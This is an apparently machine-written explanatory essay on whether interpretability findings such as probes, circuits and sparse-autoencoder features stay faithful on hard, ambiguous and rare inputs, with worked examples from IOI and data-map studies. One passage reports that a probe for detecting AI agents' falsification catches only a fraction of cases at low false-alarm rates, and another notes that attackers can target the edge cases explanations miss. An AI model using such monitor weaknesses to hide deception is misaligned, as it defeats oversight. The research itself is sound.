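# Do interpretability findings hold on the hardest and rarest inputs?

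## What interpretability findings claim and how averages hide their failures

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Developers write a network's training procedure, but training sets the weights, and in almost all cases nobody designed or understands the resulting computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a demanding standard for understanding such a network: a person should be able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

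Researchers run narrower tests. They usually pick one task, assemble inputs for it and report how well an explanation fits on average, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso observed in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). An explanation can fit well on average and still fail on difficult, ambiguous or rare inputs.

### Probes, circuits and features

Most of this work concerns language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, and the numbers computed by the layers are the model's activations. An interpretability finding is a claim about how a model computes something, or about what it represents in its activations, supported by tests on some set of inputs.

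A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. It is usually linear, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activations, which measures how far an input lies along one direction in activation space. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to tell true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" from false ones. The finding is that the model represents the truth of simple factual statements along a single direction. Researchers usually support such a claim with the probe's score on statements left out of its training. That score is often the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

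The probes for simple facts scored almost perfectly from the fourth layer on. But when Poulis and colleagues applied the probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the AUROC fell to about 0, meaning the probes ranked false statements above true ones nearly every time. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. Even a good score shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

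A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The most studied example comes from GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Researchers found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, carry out this task. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers test this claim by disabling the other attention heads and checking that the model still answers correctly.

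A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. To support this interpretation, they had another model rate how well it fit about 1,000 pieces of text on which the feature was active. Every text with strong activation concerned the bridge. They also set the feature to ten times its maximum value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

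Neither test shows how often the feature fails to fire on text about the bridge. The ratings cover only text on which the feature fired, so a passage about the bridge on which it did not fire never enters the sample. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble rigorously measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably the feature fires when the text is about the bridge. As a basic check, they fed in the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and the feature fired strongly. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the feature fires on unusual mentions of the bridge, because an encyclopedia's opening sentence is about as typical as a mention can be.

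### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation means disabling part of a model. Researchers can set a component's output to zero, replace it with its average over many prompts (mean ablation), or replace it with its value on a different prompt (resample ablation). For the IOI task, the replacement prompts have three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that many researchers prefer the last two methods because they delete the information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next.

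Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, or a model reduced to the parts that the explanation names, reproduces what the full model does. There are several ways to compare the two outputs. One can count how often the top answers coincide. One can take the gap between the scores of the right and the wrong name, and ask what percentage of the full model's gap the circuit recovers (for the original IOI circuit, 87%). Or one can compare the whole output distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far apart they are:

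$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M \parallel C)=\sum_t M(t)\,\log\frac{M(t)}{C(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the model and the circuit is the average, over possible next tokens, of the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the circuit's, with each token weighted by the model's probability. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. If the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, a circuit that gives each name 50% has a divergence of about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), while a circuit with the two probabilities swapped has a divergence of about 1.76.

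Each of these comparisons uses a single input. Researchers average them to get one number for a circuit, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness itself as an average, the expected value of the comparison over the task's inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) separates three choices behind any such score: which comparisons to draw, how to judge each one, and how to combine the judgments.

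When Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method for the IOI circuit, one reasonable variant, arguably the closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median faithfulness score well above 100%. Across individual prompts, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. So the circuit is faithful on average partly because overshoots on some prompts cancel undershoots on others. KL divergence and simple match rates avoid this cancellation because no input can contribute less than zero, but their averages can still hide a small group of bad inputs among many good ones.

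### How a good average can hide a failure

Suppose a researcher tests an explanation on 10,000 inputs and, for simplicity, each input belongs to only one kind.

| Kind of input (invented data) | Inputs | Explanation matches model | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 9,000 | 8,820 | 98% |
| Hard | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| Rare | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,520 | 95.2% |

The explanation matches on 95.2% of all inputs but fails on 140 of the 200 rare ones. Performance on the rare inputs barely changes the overall figure, which would be 96.6% if the explanation matched on all of them and 94.6% if it matched on none. A smaller test could miss these inputs entirely, since about one in eight random samples of 100 inputs would contain no rare ones.

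Real results can be more lopsided than this. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts, and it got 884 wrong. They then scored four kinds of circuit for the task, one built by hand and three found by automated search, separately on the model's successes and its errors. Under mean ablation, the circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-built circuit matched the model on 99.5% of successes and 15.2% of errors, or about 98.8% of all prompts. On the remaining errors the circuit gave the correct name, so it cannot explain why the model gave the wrong one.

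Circuits may reproduce errors less often than successes because models tend to err on close calls, where the two best answers have nearly equal scores and a small discrepancy between circuit and model can flip the choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing errors with equally close successes. On some tasks, closeness did explain the gap. With one small circuit for Llama-3.1 8B on multiple-choice science questions, agreement was 80.0% on all successes but 46.7% on the close ones, lower than the 54.9% on errors. On IOI, however, a gap remained in every setting they reported, and they showed that the circuit lacked specific components needed to reproduce errors. Restoring a selected set of omitted attention-head outputs raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, while agreement on successes fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

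Probe scores can mislead in a related way, because AUROC summarises performance over all alarm thresholds, while a working monitor has to use one. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to give them on 1%.

### Hard, ambiguous and rare inputs

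The invented table puts each input in one category, but real inputs rarely fit only one. A hard input is one that a specified model or group of people tends to get wrong. The model or group has to be specified because the 884 prompts above were hard for GPT-2 small but would trouble hardly any human reader. An ambiguous input can mean either one whose right answer is unclear to people or one on which a model's answer keeps changing during training. A rare input is of a kind seldom seen in the training data or in the test set. An input can be rare in one and common in the other, since a researcher can fill a test set with names that the training data hardly contained.

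A sentence with an unusual surname may be rare but easy, if the model only has to copy the name. Sarcastic reviews are common but can be hard, and people disagree about some of them. An obscure fact is often both rare and hard, so we can't tell from a poor score whether rarity or difficulty caused the failure. Researchers have separate measures for rarity and difficulty, including data maps, which plot a model's confidence in each training example and how much that confidence varies.

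### Four possible outcomes

When researchers move from typical inputs to hard or rare ones, there are broadly four things that they can find.

- The explanation still fits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted circuits for copying common and rare tokens from five small models. The circuits looked different on paper, but the differences made no reliable difference to what they computed.
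- The model computes the answer another way. The explanation may be right about typical inputs and simply not apply to these, whether or not the model's answer is correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues made sure that their method could detect this case, by training small networks to copy under one cue and to recall memorised pairs under another. In the six networks that demonstrably used different components for the two rules, the method did pick up the difference.
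- The model fails, and the explanation accounts for the failure. Sharkey and colleagues list the prediction of unusual failures among the ways to validate an explanation, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that researchers should use explanations to anticipate errors that existing tests miss. The model scores badly on such inputs and the explanation scores well.
- The model has nothing there to explain. It may be guessing, or the input may not contain the information that the explanation concerns.

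The last possibility is easy to mistake for a broken explanation. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained small networks to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for a quantity that the task requires. On unfamiliar data the probe's R² (the share of the variation that its predictions account for) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best possible score from the inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. Garg therefore measured how much of the available range the probe covered, from the score achievable with the simplest inputs alone to the best possible score. The probe covered 78% of that range on familiar data and 82% on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data carried less information about the quantity, and the networks represented about the same share of it as before.

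A drop in the match rate between a circuit and the model does not by itself show that the model's mechanism has changed. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) advises comparing any drop with the model's own accuracy on the same inputs, because the inputs may only be harder. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a circuit's output can also match the model's on one input while the two follow different algorithms. A handful of matches on rare inputs is therefore weak evidence that the explanation holds there.

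### When an average is enough

An average is a reasonable summary when the claim is about typical behaviour, such as that certain heads account for most of a model's performance on a task, and when a wrong explanation of an unusual case would do little harm. Even then, averages need some care. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of single connections in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and found that the effect often varied from prompt to prompt by about half its mean. The circuits they extracted from two Llama models with a billion parameters were less stable than those from GPT-2 small. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found cases where average faithfulness ranked a worse circuit above a better one that the search had already produced.

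A safety argument, by contrast, must also cover atypical inputs. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that a circuit can support a guarantee only if it describes the network's behaviour on all inputs, since attackers and optimisation processes are good at finding edge cases. In the invented example, the explanation is right only 30% of the time on rare inputs, so the 95.2% average is irrelevant if an attacker can choose those inputs. Even without an attacker, the explanation would be wrong on about 14,000 rare cases if the system handled a million requests in the same proportions.

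## How hard, ambiguous and rare inputs are identified

To score an explanation separately on hard, ambiguous or rare inputs, researchers first have to find those inputs. Most methods for finding them come from work on cleaning or shrinking training sets, not from interpretability. Different methods use records of a model's training, the finished model, people's answers, or counts in the training data. The choice of method matters because an input can look hard by one method and ordinary by another.

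### Dataset cartography

Dataset cartography sorts training examples by how a model's answer to each one develops during training. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method using RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that researchers usually fine-tune (train further) to choose between a few labels. Two of the paper's four datasets come up again below. SNLI has about 500,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. WinoGrande has about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank and two options for filling it.

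The method has four steps:

1. Train the model on the labelled examples for several epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set).
2. After each epoch, record the probability that the model gives to the right label of each example.
3. Take the mean of these probabilities, which is the example's confidence.
4. Take their standard deviation, which is the example's variability.

For an input $x_i$ with right label $y_i^*$, and with $p_e$ standing for the model's probability after epoch $e$ of $E$:

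$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y_i^*\mid x_i)\qquad\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\bigl(p_e(y_i^*\mid x_i)-\hat\mu_i\bigr)^2}$$

A data map plots every example with variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Here are four invented examples, each with two possible answers.

| Example | Probability of the right label after epochs 1 to 6 | Confidence | Variability | Region |
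|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.06 | Easy to learn |
| B | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.04, 0.06, 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 | Hard to learn |
| C | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.26 | Ambiguous |
| D | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.39 | Ambiguous |

Example C's six probabilities add up to 3.3, so their mean is 0.55. They differ from the mean by 0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.35. The squares of these differences average 0.069, and the square root of that is 0.26.

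Easy-to-learn examples are at the top left of the map, with high confidence and low variability, and were the large majority in all four datasets. Hard-to-learn examples are at the bottom left, where the model assigns the correct label a low probability throughout training. Ambiguous examples are on the right, where variability is high. The regions have no fixed borders, so Swayamdipta and colleagues selected a group by ranking the examples and taking a portion, such as the third with the highest variability.

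On a data map, "ambiguous" describes the model's behaviour during training, not whether people find the example unclear. The model's answer doesn't need to have gone back and forth. The model learned example D late and then kept it, yet D has a higher variability than C, because variability is a standard deviation and ignores the order of the epochs. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared the SNLI map with the labels that five people had given to each example. People tended to disagree about examples on which the model's confidence was low, and once confidence was known, variability added little to predictions of disagreement. Researchers who want inputs that people disagree about are therefore more likely to find them among the hard-to-learn examples than among the "ambiguous" ones.

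### Forgetting events, usable information and prediction depth

Counting forgetting events does separate C from D. A forgetting event occurs when a model that classified a training example correctly later gets it wrong. If we count a probability above 0.5 as correct, C has two forgetting events and D has none. The model never learned B, so it had nothing to forget. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018), which proposed the measure, ranks such examples as if the model had forgotten them infinitely often.

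The forgetting counts come from image classifiers that were checked on each example only when it came up in training, so they are lower bounds. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, only 31.3% had none. The most forgotten photographs tended to have unusual features. However, forgetting doesn't distinguish unusual examples from wrongly labelled ones. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, lists both as prone to it.

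Confidence, variability and forgetting all require the example to be in the training set. Pointwise V-information, or PVI, works on examples that the model has not trained on. The idea behind it is that an input can contain information that a given model cannot use. If someone encrypts a film review, the text still determines whether the review was favourable, but an ordinary classifier can no longer predict it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, defined the usable information in a single example as

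$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y)=-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y)+\log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here $g'$ is a model fine-tuned on the inputs and their labels, and $g$ is the same kind of model fine-tuned with every input replaced by an empty text, so $g$ can learn only how common each label is. PVI is therefore how much the input raises the log-probability of the right label, in bits, and a low value means a hard example. If three labels are equally common, $g$ gives each a probability of 1/3. If $g'$ then gives the right label 0.9, the PVI is about 1.4 bits. If $g'$ gives it 0.05, the PVI is about −2.7 bits, which is negative because the input made the right label less probable.

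Ethayarajh and colleagues found that predictions started to go wrong at a pointwise V-information (PVI) of about 0.5 bits in each of three datasets, including one with a different set of labels. This makes PVI more useful than accuracy for comparing difficulty across tasks. But PVI depends on the training distribution, so the same sentence can have a different PVI among film reviews than among restaurant reviews.

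Prediction depth measures how hard an input is from its activations in a trained network. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, took an input's activations at each layer, found the 30 training examples with the most similar activations there, and predicted the class by a vote among those examples' labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer where the vote matches the network's final answer and still matches it at every later layer. Harder inputs have a greater prediction depth. Because the vote is compared with the network's own answer, a new input needs no label.

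Baldock and colleagues also measured how the depth of an image changed depending on whether the network had trained on it, and this separated several reasons for difficulty. Among the bird photographs in CIFAR-10:

- Small garden birds settled early in both cases.
- Birds in flight against a blue sky settled early when the network had not trained on them, but on "airplane". When it had, they settled late.
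- Ostriches settled late when they were new to the network and early when it had trained on them.
- Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird settled late in both cases.

For the 100 clearest images of the ostrich type across all ten classes, the network's final answer was right 25% of the time, while the vote at the fourth probed layer was right 98% of the time. For these inputs, an explanation built from the middle layers would usually give the right class but fail to explain the network's output. The earlier layer's vote can't simply be used to improve accuracy, because finding these images required training on them with their labels. Baldock and colleagues expected the same pattern outside image classification but had not tested it.

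### Measures from people and from training data

The obvious measure of a question's difficulty for people is the share who get it wrong. When different people have answered different questions, researchers can use item response theory, which estimates question difficulty and people's ability together. The method requires answers from many people, and its results apply only to that group.

Disagreement among annotators is distinct from difficulty. Nearly everyone may fail a long calculation that has one undisputed answer, while a short sentence with two readings can split annotators who each find it easy. Measuring disagreement requires several labels per example, and most datasets have only one. SNLI's development set has five, but it leaves out examples where no label won a majority, which are presumably some of the most ambiguous.

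Researchers identify rare inputs by counting how often a word, a name or a pair of names appears in the training text, as later studies of seldom-mentioned facts do. They can do this only if the developer has made the text available. Rarity within a test set is easier to measure because it requires only the test set.

| Measure | What it needs | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and variability | Labelled training examples and the model's probabilities after each epoch | How hard an example is to learn, and how much its probability changes |
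| Forgetting events | Labelled training examples and repeated checks during training | Answers that the model learns and then loses |
| Pointwise V-information | Two fine-tuned models and a label for each test example | How little an input helps the model predict its label |
| Prediction depth | A finished classifier and its activations on the training set | How late in the network the answer settles |
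| Human error | Answers from many people | Difficulty for those people |
| Human disagreement | Several labels for each example | Ambiguity for people |
| Training-data counts | The training data | Rarity |

### Mislabelled examples

An example that seems hard may have the wrong label. One SNLI pair describes a woman laughing and then states that she is not laughing, yet it is labeled as entailment. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it among the ten hardest examples in the test set, with a PVI of −7.9 bits. Toneva and colleagues deliberately changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random. The images forgotten most often were ones with changed labels, and every image with a changed label was forgotten at least once during training.

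Swayamdipta and colleagues estimated how common such errors are. They flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, retrained the model, and fitted a simple classifier to separate flipped from unflipped examples using only the model's confidence on each one. They then applied the classifier to the original dataset and repeated the procedure for SNLI. Finally, they relabelled a sample from each dataset by hand without seeing the existing labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the examples the classifier flagged were mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%.

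That classifier used only confidence, so the examples it flagged were those with the lowest confidence. In SNLI, it flagged about 15,000 examples, or 3% of the dataset. A researcher who tested an explanation on the "hardest 3%" of SNLI would therefore be using a set in which roughly three out of four examples have a wrong or unclear label. In WinoGrande, whose makers had checked its labels more strictly, the classifier flagged only 31 of 40,000 examples.

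The effect of a wrong label depends on the kind of explanation being tested. It can make a truth probe's correct reading look like a failure. In a test of whether a circuit matches the full model, it doesn't change the result for that input and only puts the input in the wrong group. In both cases the remedy is to have people check the hard group before drawing conclusions from it, which is feasible because the group is small.

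### Differences between models and between measures

A difficulty measure computed with one model may not hold for another. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that similar models produce similar data maps overall, but that a given example can fall in different regions. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared PVI scores from four small language models. On SNLI, the correlation between any two models was above 0.80, so mostly the same examples were hard for all four. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. The researchers attribute the lower correlations to CoLA containing less information that these models can use, which makes the scores noisier.

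*Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared ten difficulty scores for the training images of CIFAR-10, including average loss, average accuracy and forgetting events. When the scores were averaged over many training runs, every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6, and a single common component accounted for about 85% of the variation. This suggests that training examples have something like a general difficulty. The comparison left out examples held back from training, for which earlier work had suggested a second kind of difficulty. Kwok and colleagues could not say whether variability in a data map measures this second kind.

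Rankings of individual examples were much less reliable. When images were ranked by their average score over five runs, and again over another five, the typical image moved by 3% to 10% of the ranking, or 1,500 to 5,000 places out of 50,000. Between 5% and 20% of images switched between the easier and harder halves. Hard images generally varied more between runs than easy ones. Many images also became reliably easier or harder when the network's architecture changed, and the scores of eight well-chosen images were enough to tell two architectures apart.

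I would trust these scores to divide inputs into a few broad groups, preferably after several runs, but not to identify the hundred hardest. Where possible, the scores should come from the model under study.

### Large language models

That last condition is difficult to meet with a large language model. Such a model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, and a fair test question should not be in that text at all. There is therefore no record of how the model's answer to the question changed from epoch to epoch, which an ordinary data map requires. PVI requires fine-tuning the model twice, and Ethayarajh and colleagues left extending it to open-ended text for future work.

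Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can help identify ambiguous examples that have no labels. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used them in *WANLI* to find ambiguous examples among new sentence pairs written by GPT-3. They ran each pair through the copies of a RoBERTa classifier saved after each epoch. Since the pairs had no labels, they calculated the standard deviation of each possible label's probability across checkpoints and kept the largest. The result correlated highly with ordinary variability, which uses only the correct label's probability. The method still requires saved checkpoints from a model trained on the task.

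A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so researchers can ask it the same question many times and use the share of correct answers to measure how easy the question is for that model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, drew 50 answers per question from small models and 5 from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Five answers give a rough estimate. If the model gets a question right half the time, the standard error is 0.22 with 5 answers and 0.07 with 50. The result also depends on the settings, because a question that is hard in one attempt may be easy if the model can reason for longer or if its most common answer over several attempts is used.

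Sampling gives less information than a data map. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the success rate determines the spread of the scores, so the map's two axes reduce to one. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time and a model that gives fifty different wrong answers both score zero, and telling them apart requires reading the answers.

### Reading difficulty from activations

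If a model's activations contained an estimate of difficulty, a probe could sort questions by difficulty without sampling any answers. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 open models to predict difficulty ratings from the activations just after the end of a question. The ratings came from human performance for problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and Codeforces, a programming website. Ratings for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, came from the success rates of other language models.

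Lugoloobi and Russell scored the probes by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With the best model for each dataset, the correlation was 0.88 for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. Even the weakest model reached 0.82 on AMC. They concluded that models represent what people find hard better than what language models find hard. But the difficulty ratings came from people for AMC and Codeforces and from language models for GSM8K, and GSM8K might be harder to rank for other reasons.

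Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues removed that doubt by using both kinds of rating on the same AMC problems. They also used each model's own success rate instead of the success rates of other models. Probes again predicted human difficulty well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate less well, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with its own success rate fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.40 at the highest. As the model reasoned for longer, the probe's predictions of its success also became less related to human difficulty. Some of the gap between the two kinds of rating may be noise, because each success rate for this model is based on five answers.

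A simple model that used only the words in a problem, and no activations, reached 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, which makes the high figures there less striking. Much of what makes a competition problem hard for students evidently shows in its vocabulary. For the model's own success rate, the same method reached only 0.25 to 0.47, so the activations added more, even though the final correlations were lower.

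Human difficulty ratings are also a poor substitute for a measure of what is difficult for the model. On the AMC problems, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted the model's failures better than human ratings did at every reasoning setting. A test set sorted by human ratings may therefore contain a "hard" group that a strong model usually solves. But a difficulty probe is itself an interpretability finding, and this one became less accurate as the model got better at the problems, so it needs checking against sampled answers before anyone uses it to sort inputs.

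### Are hard examples harder to explain?

In *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022) used a data map to compare explanations of easy and hard examples. These were written explanations, which are very different from probes and circuits. The researchers ranked WinoGrande sentences by RoBERTa-large's confidence and had people write a general rule for each of the 500 easiest, the 500 hardest and 100 in between. Each rule had to take the form "if X …, then …" without naming the options. They also had GPT-3 write rules for 100 easy and 100 hard sentences, among others, giving it the right answer for each sentence and five similar sentences with human-written rules. To keep out bad labels, they dropped sentences whose answer the human writers disputed.

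Other people then judged the rules in pairs. On easy sentences, GPT-3's rules supported the answer about as well as the human ones, though the human rules applied more widely. On hard sentences, the judges preferred the human rules more often, by 40 percentage points for support and 38 for generality. In one hard sentence, a bookcase would not go through a door because something "was not narrow enough". The correct answer is the bookcase, but GPT-3's rule implied it was the door.

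These judgments measure how acceptable people find an explanation, not how faithfully it describes the model. GPT-3 was given the answer it had to explain and might not have chosen it, and nobody compared its rules with its internal computation. So we can't infer from the result whether a circuit or a probe fits worse on hard inputs. A rule could be convincing and still misdescribe the computation, and the model could write a clumsy rule even if its mechanism is the same on easy and hard sentences.

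The difficulty ranking also came from RoBERTa, while GPT-3 wrote the explanations. Saha and colleagues argue that the easiest sentences for one model are very unlikely to be the hardest for the other, which is reasonable for groups taken from opposite ends of a ranking. People had trouble with the hard group too, and only about two-thirds of their rules for those sentences were acceptably general.

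## Three language-model circuits tested on their worst inputs

The difficulty measures above sort inputs without reference to any explanation. A more direct approach is to run an explanation on many inputs and examine those it fits worst. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three circuits published by other researchers. All three carry out simple tasks in small models. Two are in GPT-2 small, and the third is in a four-layer model.

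### The tasks and the IOI mechanism

For indirect object identification (IOI), the claimed method is to find all the names, discard the repeated one and output what remains. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the attention heads divide the work as follows (a head "attends" to a token when it draws information from it):

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", which produces a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads produce a similar signal by a longer route, using information that previous-token heads copied from the first "John" to the word after it.
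2. At the end of the prompt, inhibition heads pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

This account doesn't depend on the place or the gift, so it should make no difference whether John gives Mary a snack or a kiss.

In the greater-than task, the prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", and any two-digit number above 73 completes it correctly.

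In docstring completion, a language model continues a docstring, which is a description that programmers write inside a Python function. Docstrings often have a line for each of the function's parameters (its named inputs). In one prompt, the parameters include `fields`, `model` and `old`, in that order. The docstring has already described `fields` and `model`, so the next word should be `old`.

### A million pairs of prompts

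For each task, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso sampled 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 patch prompts, whose only purpose is to supply replacement values. A patch prompt has the same form as an ordinary one but lacks the clue to the answer. In IOI it has three different names, and in greater-than its year always ends in 01. The test of one pair has four steps:

1. Run the full model on the ordinary prompt and record its probabilities for the next token.
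2. Run the full model on the patch prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the ordinary prompt again, but give every connection outside the circuit its value from the patch prompt.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the outputs of steps 1 and 3.

Combining every ordinary prompt with every patch prompt gave a million pairs per task. The circuits' discoverers had matched the prompts in each pair more closely. Both prompts had the same place and object in IOI, and the same event and century in greater-than. In docstring completion, only the parameter names differed. An appendix reports the same test on a million pairs matched in this way.

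| Task and pairing | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, freely mixed | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring, freely mixed | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring, matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than, freely mixed | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With free mixing, even the average fit is poor. If the model were certain of its answer, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 0.6%. So the headline result for IOI isn't really a case of a circuit that fits well on average but badly on a few inputs. The matched result is closer to that, with a mean of 0.59 and a maximum 15 times as large.

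Free mixing is a fair test of the claim that the IOI mechanism ignores the place and the object, since changing them should then do no harm. But the patch prompt also influences things the circuit was never meant to explain, such as whether the next word should be a name. In eight of the ten worst mixed pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them", which is a natural way to continue a patch prompt like "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to". The original IOI study scored only the choice between the two names, whereas KL divergence covers every possible next word.

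The published figures for mixed pairs are also inconsistent. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, with divergences of 13.50 and 13.35, the circuit's most likely next word is still the right name. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so its most likely token always has a probability of at least about 1 in 50,000, and the divergence in these pairs could hardly exceed 11. Either the divergences or the outputs printed beside them must be wrong. The matched IOI list has no such impossible values, although its largest divergence is 7.07 and the summary's is 8.83, perhaps because the two came from different samples. For both reasons, the matched figures deserve more weight.

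### Romantic objects in IOI

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst IOI prompts often involved romantic objects. On mixed pairs, the evidence for this is thin. Six of the ten worst pairs have a kiss or a necklace, but the single worst has a basketball. The ten pairs also contain only six different ordinary prompts, three of them about a basketball, two about a necklace and one about a kiss. Another pattern fits all ten equally well: someone with a typically male name gives something to someone with a typically female name, and the names in the patch prompt are all typically male.

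They also grouped the whole sample by the object in each prompt. At the extreme percentiles, the circuit did especially badly on prompts with kisses or necklaces, and on those with some other objects and combinations of object and place. Each of the eight objects appeared in only about 125 of the 1,000 ordinary prompts, so a few unusual prompts could have a large effect on these percentiles.

Among the matched pairs, seven of the ten worst involve a kiss or a necklace, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The failures are also more serious, because in all ten pairs the circuit's top answer was the repeated name, which the mechanism should suppress. One prompt begins "Then, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house" and continues with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The model answered "Stephen", but the circuit answered "Jacob".

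The wording may matter as well. All ten of the worst matched prompts contain "had a lot of fun at the", while all ten of the worst mixed prompts contain "went to the". The published breakdown covers objects and places but not sentence templates, so it can't show whether the difference comes from the wording or from which templates were in each sample.

To explain these outputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested that some components outside the circuit are normally inactive but become active when romantic objects appear. This was a guess, and they did not identify any such component. The matched pairs are evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which a component responds only to the word "kiss". The patch prompt in those pairs contains the same object, so such a component would have the same value with or without the ablation. A component that responds to the object and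 the names together could still be responsible.

### The "file" parameter and the late years

Seven of the ten worst mixed docstring pairs use the same patch prompt, whose parameters include `file`, `filename` and `files`. In all seven, the circuit's top answer was `file`, which does not appear in the ordinary prompt. Only connections outside the circuit carry values from the patch prompt, so `file` must have come through them. Those connections can therefore strongly influence which parameter name the model outputs.

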